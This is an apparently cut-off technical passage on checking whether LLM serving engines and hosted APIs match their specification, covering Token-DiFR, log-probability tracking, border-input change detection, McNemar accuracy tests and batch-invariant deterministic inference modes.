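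The verifier uses teacher forcing, feeding the prompt and the whole suspect output through the trusted model in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. Teacher forcing also prevents a harmless early swap from hiding a serious later error, which can happen in GRIEF's algorithm. At temperature zero, the random numbers drop out and the score is the logit gap to the top token.

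A single token is rarely enough to tell a fault from noise, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs, meaning runs that followed the specification. Before averaging, it caps the largest scores so that a few extreme values do not dominate.

### What the planted faults showed

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts in up to 512 tokens each. The reference setup ran vLLM on one H200 GPU, in bfloat16 at temperature 1. The alternative setups without planted faults used an A100, four GPUs of either type, or Hugging Face's Transformers library.

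The experiments introduced four faults, one at a time. One fault stored the model's weights in 4 bits, and another stored the KV cache in FP8, an 8-bit format. Both are forms of quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. The other two faults were a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1. In a separate experiment, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked with equal probability from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates.

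They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A stricter version counts only thresholds that give at most 1% false alarms, and is scaled so that 0.5 still means guessing. The stricter figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, were as follows.

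| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

In the paper's headline result, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens with an ordinary AUC of 0.9993. With false alarms held to 1%, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977, and near-perfect detection takes up to 1,000 tokens. The stricter figure matters more to an engineer who checks thousands of healthy batches for each faulty one.

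Detecting a faulty run takes so many tokens because most of its tokens are correct. According to the paper, over 98% of tokens match between an honest server and the verifier. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, about 99% matched in every honest configuration. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate ranged from 99.9% on identical hardware to 97% on an A100 and 95% with the Transformers library. With 4-bit weights, 92 to 93% of tokens still matched.

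The sampler that picked between the top two candidates matched on 99% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than the honest A100 runs did. The fault affects only one token in 100, and half the time it picks the top candidate anyway. Token-DiFR still detected it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the highest-scoring 0.1% of tokens scored at least 2.45 with the fault, while the same cutoff was no higher than 0.15 in the honest runs. In the Qwen model, the cutoff was 1.86 with the fault and 4.02 for the honest A100 runs, so the average score could no longer separate them once the baseline pooled several honest configurations.

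Averaging was a poor choice for such a rare fault. When Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the honest runs' 99.99th percentile to zero, they detected the same fault perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The reference sampler leaves out very unlikely tokens. Their tables suggest the method works because the faulty run contained more tokens that the verifier would have left out, about 31 per 10,000 against at most 12 in the honest vLLM runs. They recommend running several such summaries side by side, because the one that works best for rare errors is weaker at detecting small errors that affect every token.

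When the baseline contained only runs on the same GPU type and engine as the reference, Token-DiFR detected every planted fault in the Qwen model, including the temperature of 1.1, within a few thousand tokens.

### Where noise ends

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, runs with no planted fault looked faulty when they used the Transformers library. They averaged a score of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights and 0.02 for the FP8 cache. One token in 100 scored at least 2.26, compared with 1.35 for 4-bit weights. Neither 8-billion-parameter model showed anything similar. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the mixture-of-experts design or some detail of the two programs.

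They left these runs out of the main baseline because they considered differences as large as those from an FP8 cache too large to accept as noise. When they included the runs, the FP8 cache became hard to detect, but 4-bit weights and wrong seeds still stood out.

That decision is defensible, but the measurements did not require it. The researchers kept the single-A100 runs in the baseline. Those runs had an average score of 0.02 and a 99th percentile of 0.61, about the same as the FP8 cache (0.02 and 0.52). The published detection rates for this model therefore depend on a choice the researchers made after seeing the scores. Someone who regards Transformers as the correct implementation would have to suspect vLLM instead.

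Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and let users decide which differences to accept. For everyday use, they suggest picking one reference engine and one deliberate disturbance, such as an FP8 cache, and treating the differences it causes as the limit of noise. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead uses an idealized full-precision run as its reference. Rounding alone should then produce a stable spread of distances from that reference, and a substituted or heavily quantized model should fall outside it. Such a comparison could show whether vLLM or Transformers was further from the exact result, but not what distance is acceptable.

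### Scoring without a seed

Cross-entropy is a simpler score that needs no seed. It is the negative log-probability that the trusted model gives to the returned token, averaged over many tokens. In the example above, `ask_clarify` scores worse than `lookup_order` (1.73 against 0.23), even though it was the correct draw. This sampling noise averages out over many tokens, but cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization.

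For the Qwen mixture-of-experts model with the pooled baseline, cross-entropy detected both the temperature of 1.1 and the top-two sampler, which the average Token-DiFR score missed. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common everywhere, which directly raises average cross-entropy, from 0.27 to 0.29 in the Qwen model and from 0.51 to 0.62 in Llama.

Average cross-entropy can miss two deviations that cancel each other out. In Qwen3-8B, 4-bit weights raised it from 0.38 to 0.40, and lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought it back to 0.37. The average Token-DiFR score rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. Karvonen and colleagues present this as a way for a dishonest provider to cheat, but two accidental misconfigurations could also hide each other. Average cross-entropy also depends on the text. A correct list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a correct list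 of random ones, so the suspect and baseline runs need similar prompts.

Activation-DiFR, the paper's second method, compares the model's internal values, called activations, instead of its choice of token. The activations at each position form a list of thousands of numbers. The server multiplies this list by a random matrix to shrink it to a few numbers, and the verifier does the same with its own activations. The score is the distance between the two short lists. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so little information is lost.

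Comparing activation fingerprints is far more sensitive than comparing tokens, because activations differ even where the tokens match. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an ordinary AUC of 0.9997, and 16 tokens were enough to detect the FP8 cache. However, the operator has to modify the engine to record the activations, and the method cannot check the sampler, because the fingerprints would match for any text the server returned, as long as it computed that text's activations correctly.

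### Watching a hosted service for changes

Token-DiFR, cross-entropy and Activation-DiFR all need the model's weights. A customer of a commercial service has neither the weights nor a trusted copy, but can compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this with one-token answers to the prompt "x".

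Some services return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with each answer. Numerical noise makes these values fluctuate, so the test sends the prompt several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. It then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Suppose three tokens average −0.40, −1.30 and −3.10 in the first period and −0.46, −1.22 and −3.00 in the second. The differences are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and their mean is 0.08.

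A permutation test checks whether a difference of 0.08 is unusual. It pools the answers from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004. The test requires no assumption about how the noise is distributed.

To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new examples, for between 1 and 512 steps. Others have random noise added to their weights or a share of their weights removed. Applying these changes to five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 variants. The researchers mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to make the numerical noise realistic, and used ten answers from each version per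 test.

| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the evidence that one is more accurate overall is modest, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required a loss of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing a loss of half. All three methods had trouble detecting light fine-tuning by LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters. In one model,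 a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) every hour for more than four months. Live services have no ground truth, so they used a very strict threshold. The difference between two adjacent 24-hour windows had to exceed its usual value by 12 standard deviations and also be above 1.0. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When they wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, and the rates of false alarms and missed changes on live services are unknown.

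### Near-ties as detectors

Many services return only text. To detect changes in these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use the near-ties that cause trouble elsewhere. They look for "border inputs", prompts whose two most likely first tokens are so close in probability that the answer varies even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens then appears every time.

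In the simplest case, there are two candidate tokens, and the first has probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), where *z* is the logit gap and *T* is the temperature. The statistical information that one sampled token carries about a small change in *z* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². If the tokens are exactly tied, *p* stays at 0.5, so the information is 1/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If there is any gap, the information approaches zero instead, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*².

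| Temperature | Information at an exact tie | Information at a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.018 |

The paper proves the general version for a full vocabulary and almost any small change to the weights. Exact ties should almost never happen if logits can take any value, but 16-bit arithmetic makes them fairly common, as Felicio's measurements showed.

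The resulting method, B3IT, sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts, and later checks collect three answers per prompt. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

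The theory describes sampling at a very low temperature, but at temperature zero an engine makes no random draw, so the variation that B3IT uses there comes from numerical noise. An engine with batch-invariant kernels would give identical answers to repeated prompts, and the search would find no border inputs unless it used a temperature slightly above zero. A change in the traffic or the GPUs could also change how often each of two tied tokens is chosen, even if the model stays the same.

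Border inputs seem to be common on real services. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. For 23 days, they also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection and saw lasting changes on eight. Only one of the eight was confirmed, by a public changelog entry in which the provider Together AI said it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The 2025 study had no such confirmation.

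### A paired test for lost accuracy

Log-probability tracking and B3IT show that a service has changed, but not whether its answers have become worse. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test for that by giving the same graded questions to a baseline system and a modified one, then applying an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test to the results.

The test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two systems answers correctly. Let *b* be the number that only the baseline gets right and *c* the number that only the modified system gets right. If the two systems are equally accurate, each of these "flips" is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the chance of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses.

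Take an invented set of 200 questions.

| | Modified system right | Modified system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 120 | 14 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 5 | 61 |

Accuracy has fallen from 134 correct answers (67%) to 125 (62.5%). Nineteen answers changed between right and wrong, 14 of them from right to wrong. The chance of 14 or more heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin is 16,664/524,288, or about 0.032, so the loss is significant at the 5% level. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.17 and would not detect the loss, because it would count the difficulty of the questions as random variation even though both systems answered the same ones.

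Kübler and colleagues applied this to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline.

| Change to the system | Losses (*b*) | Gains (*c*) | Questions that flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| A100 instead of H100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| FP8 cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.000017 |
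| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The two FP8 rows show that the number of flips is a poor measure of damage. Both changes altered the result on about 9% of questions, but with FP8 weights and activations the gains and losses cancelled out. The FP8 cache lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points, a drop small enough that many engineers would have dismissed it. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from one mathematics benchmark, where the model writes long solutions and rounding has many chances to change the result.

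The test needs many questions to have enough power, but some questions add almost nothing. Kübler and colleagues found that nearly half the questions in one large benchmark never flipped in ten runs at a temperature of 0.3. Without those questions, the test kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights.

They also combine the six benchmarks in three ways and flag a system if any of the three p-values is below 5%. They calculate that this rule could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. The rule flags an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost only 0.11 points overall, with p-values of 0.21, 0.014 and 0.013. This could be a real loss on one or two of the smaller benchmarks, or a false alarm, since some are to be expected when testing this many variants.

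### Changed, worse or broken

No test in this section directly measures whether a system has departed from its specification. For example, log-probability tracking detected a change at one provider where the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This was probably a cosmetic update to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The change was real, but there is no evidence that it made the model's answers worse.

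Karvonen and colleagues met the same difficulty when they checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and scored about half a million tokens per service. Groq scored between the bfloat16 reference and an FP8 cache. Silicon Flow, which advertised an FP8 model, scored close to one. The other three services scored higher. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older version of Llama's prompt template, so the model was answering slightly different text. Karvonen and colleagues treat the high scores as evidence of a different specification and draw no conclusion about quality.

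Lower accuracy does not prove a fault either. An operator who chooses an FP8 cache to save memory may accept a loss of 0.79 points, and the engine is then working as intended. The same loss would point to a fault if the operator had changed only the kernels, since that change should not affect accuracy.

In one case, Kübler and colleagues found what looks like a bug. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B answered 17.7% of questions correctly in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original model. Quantization usually lowers accuracy by a point or two, so they ran some of the questions on the same 4-bit weights in the Transformers library, where accuracy fell much less. The weights were therefore mostly sound, and they concluded that vLLM probably had a bug. They did not need a statistical test to detect a 39-point drop, but running the weights in a second engine let them locate the problem.

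Tests that compare a service with its own past miss any fault that was there from the start, as does a clean replay on the same engine. A broken file can still be reproduced exactly, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of quantized model files in public collections, treats whether a file is reproducible and whether it works as separate questions.

### Which tests an outsider can run

The choice of test often depends on what the tester can access. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which the tester has a trusted copy of the model but the service returns only text. The test sends each fixed prompt many times, sorts the replies into categories chosen in advance, and compares each category's frequency with the trusted copy's probabilities.

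| Test | Needed from the service | Needed by the tester | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Tokens, seed and sampling method, or greedy output | Weights and a trusted engine | Output departs from the reference |
| Cross-entropy | Tokens | Weights and a trusted engine | Output is unusually unlikely under the reference |
| Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints from inside the engine | Weights and a trusted engine | Computation departs from the reference |
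| *Ventor-QTest* | Many text replies per prompt | Probabilities from a trusted copy | Replies have different frequencies |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | Earlier answers | Something changed |
| B3IT | One token at temperature zero | Earlier answers | Something changed |
| McNemar's test | Answers to graded questions | Baseline answers to the same questions | Accuracy fell on these questions |

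Only a minority of services return log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them. These included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Access can also become more expensive without warning. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, so a test that needs only one token now costs more.

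Later information about the largest providers comes mostly from users' reports, and the availability of log-probabilities varies by model and even by request. OpenAI's reasoning models had returned none since o1-preview, according to a forum thread titled *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. In January 2026, according to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models returned them with reasoning switched off, but gave an empty list whenever the request also required a fixed output format. By March, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned up to 20 per position, while other GPT-5 models rejected requests for them.

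In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that requests for them had started to fail on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and one user reported the same for Gemini 2.5. J_Kvt, in the more recent *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got them from 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Google's newer Interactions interface has no setting for them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

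These reports do not cover the latest models or any of Anthropic's, and settings that worked one month failed the next. Sending a single request with a one-letter prompt is a more reliable way to check whether a setting works than reading the provider's announcement.

Seed settings are of limited use. *Determinism & debugging*, a developer's guide, notes that OpenAI and Azure describe theirs as a best effort with no guarantee of identical output. LangChain4j's *Google AI Gemini* documentation lists a seed setting for Gemini too. Token-DiFR also requires the verifier to know how the service turns the seed into random numbers and to have the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check closed models. For open-weight models, a customer can request greedy output and do without the seed, but this checks only the greedy setting and would miss a fault in the random sampler.

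## Replay when the engine is made deterministic

The tests above allow for some numerical noise and flag only the differences that exceed it. Engineers who run their own serving engine can instead remove the noise. If the engine returns exactly the same output for a request regardless of what else it is processing, the tolerance ε can be zero, and any mismatch between two runs needs an explanation.

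### Fixing the order of addition

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch-invariant kernels with the example of summing a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two cores. If the batch contains only this row, an ordinary kernel gives each core half of it and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four rows, each core handles whole rows, and the kernel computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same grouping in both cases.

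Operations that treat each number separately need no change. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that contain long sums.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token by dividing each number by the square root of their average square. This means adding up thousands of squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole list to one core. In a large batch, each core works through several lists in turn, so the order of addition within each list stays the same. In a small batch, an ordinary kernel would split the lists to keep all the cores busy, but the batch-invariant kernel leaves some idle.

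A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 × 1,024 output in tiles of 128 × 128 has only 64 tiles, too few for a GPU with more than 100 cores, so ordinary libraries also split the sums across cores. For small batches, they also switch to other hardware instructions, which may add numbers in a different order. The simplest way to keep the order fixed is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size, even where it is slow.

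Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and the engine may already have some of these in its KV cache. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs only four, so it groups the additions differently. The batch-invariant version writes the new keys and values into the cache first and then reads everything from there.

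The kernel must also split long texts at the same places every time. If it divides 1,000 tokens into four equal splits, each holds 250. If the engine processes the thousandth token in a chunk that ends at token 1,200, each split holds 300 and the boundaries move. Fixing the split size and letting the number of splits vary keeps the boundaries in place. With a size of 256, they always fall after tokens 256, 512, 768 and so on.

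### What the first deterministic modes achieved

With these kernels, the prompt that had produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs produced the same completion all 1,000 times. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 matching runs alone only rule out a divergence rate above about 0.3%. The kernels' design is a stronger reason to expect agreement, because it removes the cause of the variation.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. A better attention kernel reduced the latter to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the ordinary kernels.

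SGLang's developers built a deterministic mode on this work in the same month, September 2025. LMSYS tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three sets of attention kernels, and counted the different outputs in 50 trials. A count of 1 means all 50 trials gave the same output. The last two columns give a separate count for each kind of prompt.

| Mode and attention kernels | One prompt, varying batch size | Short and long prompts mixed | Prompts cut from one long text |
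|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, FlashInfer | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 18, 2 |
| Normal, FlashAttention-3 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 |
| Normal, Triton | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 |
| Deterministic, all three | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The developers also had to change how SGLang cuts prompts into chunks. In their example, two 6,000-token prompts arrive together, a chunk holds 8,192 tokens, and the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048. Normally, the first chunk takes all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece. If the first prompt had a different length, the cut would fall elsewhere. Deterministic mode moves the cut back to the end of a full piece.

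The mode derives the sampler's random numbers from a seed supplied with each request when the temperature is above zero. Across the workloads LMSYS tested, the mode took 34% longer on average with FlashInfer and FlashAttention-3, and 45 to 55% longer with Triton. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### Generating first and verifying afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs repeatable output. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode. Their own system, LLM-42 (January 2026), produced 911 while guaranteeing repeatable output for one of the 11.

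LLM-42 relies on the observation that token-level inconsistencies are rare until the first changed token spreads through the rest of the answer. It is therefore cheaper to catch that token than to prevent it:

1. The engine processes the prompt without mixing in other requests' prompts, so the first output token is always the same.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is running.
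3. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass that always has the same shape, and therefore the same order of addition.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that position, and discards the rest.
5. It overwrites the KV cache for the accepted tokens with the recomputed values and continues from there.

The last step is necessary because two runs can produce the same token but store slightly different vectors for it, which could change a later token.

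When all 4,096 requests needed repeatable output, the engine discarded tokens 96 times on a set of chat conversations and 3,351 times on a set of scientific papers. It recomputed 0.32% of tokens for the conversations and 10.97% for the papers.

Each rollback marks a place where the engine under load and a controlled recomputation disagreed. Most will be near-ties, but a rollback with a large log-probability gap deserves investigation as a possible fault. Operators who don't log rollbacks may never notice such a fault, because the recomputation can correct the answer before the user sees it.

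Newer systems have reduced the slowdown further. *CoRun* keeps the ordinary kernels but controls the shapes they receive by processing each prompt alone and padding every decode batch to the same size. One decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary execution, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. *Detent*, from November 2026, uses fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes the values the engine uses to choose between them. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the model's training and inference, with minimal overhead.

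### Where production modes still differ

Identical text does not prove that the underlying numbers are identical, so *Vosti* (September 2026) compares complete sets of logits bit by bit. Its experiments used recent versions of vLLM and SGLang on one H200 GPU, with four kinds of variation:

- **Batch:** the same prompt runs alone and in batches of different sizes and orders.
- **Chunking:** the engine reads the same prompt whole and in chunks.
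- **Prefill against decode:** the engine generates a response token by token, and a second engine then reads the same text as a prompt.
- **Prefix reuse:** the engine computes a prompt from scratch and again with part of it in the cache.

The table gives the number of comparisons in which every bit matched.

| Model | Engine and attention kernels | Batch (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
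|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, normal | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| | vLLM, deterministic, either kernel set | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| | SGLang, normal | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| | SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, normal | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| | vLLM, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
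| | vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| | SGLang, normal | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| | SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

For Llama, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison, but SGLang with Triton kernels matched in only 3 of 384 prefill-decode pairs because it uses different algorithms for the two phases. This is consistent with the 50 identical trials that LMSYS reported, since those trials repeated the same generation. The mismatch between prefill and decode matters when an engine evicts part of an answer from its cache and later processes it again as a prompt, and in seed-synchronised scoring, which processes a finished answer in one pass.

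For Gemma3-4B, every production deterministic configuration had mismatches in all four tests. Some of the model's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In both engines, whether FlashAttention-3 applies that window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and this also affects how it groups its additions. A long request from one user can therefore still change the rounding in the computation of another user's answer.

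These counts do not estimate how often ordinary traffic would cause a mismatch, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen near the boundaries where kernels change behaviour. Two sets of logits can also differ in a single bit without changing any token, and Vosti's developers point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. But if an engineer sets ε to zero, even one harmless mismatch will cause a false alarm.

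*Detent* reports another gap, in SGLang's seeded sampling. The output was stable when every request in the batch sampled at a temperature, but it changed in all 20 test cases where one other request used greedy decoding or top-p (which excludes unlikely tokens before the draw). It is therefore worth testing a deterministic mode with the same model, kernels and sampling settings as the investigation.

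Vosti is an inference engine built to close these gaps. It fixes its kernels in advance, and a computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and cache. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. It generates tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's, and it runs on only one GPU.

### When one replay is enough

If deterministic mode works as intended, a request's output depends only on the request, its seed and the deployment. An anomaly that comes from the request alone will then recur either on every replay or on none, so one replay is enough to tell. Further identical replays add almost no information, so it is better to vary the batch, chunk size or cache contents in later runs.

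Exact comparison also removes several weaknesses of GRIEF's log-probability check. If the original run stored its log-probabilities, the engineer can detect corruption that changes no tokens. The engineer also won't mistake a fault that flips a near-tie between tokens for rounding, or miss a later error because a harmless token swap came first.

Making the engine deterministic leaves fewer differences to investigate. *Detent* describes a test in which SGLang ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of load. In normal mode, the text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, while in deterministic mode neither changed for any problem.

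Faults that depend on overlapping requests can still have any reproduction rate between 0 and 1, because deterministic arithmetic does not fix when requests arrive, queue or evict each other's cached text. The engineer still has to run the workload many times, but no longer needs a two-thirds vote, because batch-dependent rounding cannot explain even one changed output in 30 runs.

An anomaly first seen on a busy server can be replayed both ways on a deterministic engine:

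| Request alone | Whole workload recreated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly returns | Anomaly returns | The model's own behaviour, or a fault that is always present |
| Normal output | Anomaly returns | A fault in how the engine handles overlapping requests |
| Normal output | Normal output | Rounding on the original server, or a fault that did not recur |

### Repeatable and wrong

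The top row of the table is ambiguous because an engine can be deterministic and still be wrong. *Vosti* gives the extreme example of an engine that would pass every test of determinism by setting every logit to zero and always returning token zero. Vosti's proof shows only that outputs repeat, not that they are the outputs the model should give.

Real kernels have failed in the same repeatable way. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in xFormers, a library of attention kernels. One kernel stored the number of remaining tokens in a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On longer inputs the number overflowed, and the kernel returned invalid values. Replaying such an input on the same engine reproduces the error, so the original output and the replay agree.

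Determinism does not make the arithmetic more accurate. If a 16-bit sum loses too much precision, fixing the order of addition makes it lose the same precision each time. *Ekka* (2026), a study of vLLM and SGLang errors that produce bad output without an error message, attributes about 19% of them to floating-point instability alone.

### Faults that disappear in deterministic mode

The bottom row of the table is ambiguous for a different reason. Developers make the engine deterministic by replacing kernels and restricting the scheduler, which may switch off the code that contains the fault.

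According to Gao and colleagues, a matrix multiplication in CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of matrix kernels, hung for a few specific shapes because the cores sharing a sum did not coordinate properly. The kernel used a method called stream-K, which splits the sums for different tiles in different ways. When users disabled the faulty path, the same workload finished. A batch-invariant engine would not use stream-K, because stream-K would make a row's result depend on its position in the batch. An engineer who replayed the workload on such an engine would see it finish and might wrongly conclude that the original hang was an accident.

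Replay in deterministic mode can also miss a fault in the sampler. In FlashInfer, a sampling kernel used the same memory for an input and an output, and sometimes returned token IDs outside the vocabulary even when only one token had nonzero probability. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a different sampling function, so a replay in that mode might never run the faulty code.

Deterministic mode also changes timing. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 2.15 seconds in SGLang's normal mode and 4.64 seconds in its deterministic mode. If clients send requests at the original times, more of them overlap on the slower server, and the engine forms different batches and evicts different cached text. This could suppress a timing fault or make it more frequent. CoRun never processes two prompts in the same pass, so it cannot reproduce a fault that occurs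 only when prompts share a pass.

### Replaying with the original kernels

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact replay is often possible without a deterministic mode. Unmodified versions of vLLM and the Transformers library gave bit-identical log-probabilities whenever the replay used the same GPU model, weights, software versions, division of work between GPUs, and batch size. Operators usually know all of these except the batch size, which they can record with one extra number per step. If the engine mixes prompt processing and generation in one batch, they also need each text's length and which of the two phases it was in.

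Changing the words in the other requests never affected the result, which fits the rounding explanation for the disputed vLLM flaw.

The method has exceptions. Cankaya found that some kernels for models with integer weights use atomic adds, which made the kernels' results vary between identical runs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave repeatable output with one kernel for its compressed weights but not with another.

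Replaying the recorded batches keeps the original kernels and any faults in them, but also the original rounding, so it is most useful together with a replay in deterministic mode. If an anomaly returns with the original kernels but disappears in deterministic mode, the engineer can check the log-probability gap where the two runs first differ. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests that deterministic mode avoided a real fault.

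### Exact equality or a tolerance

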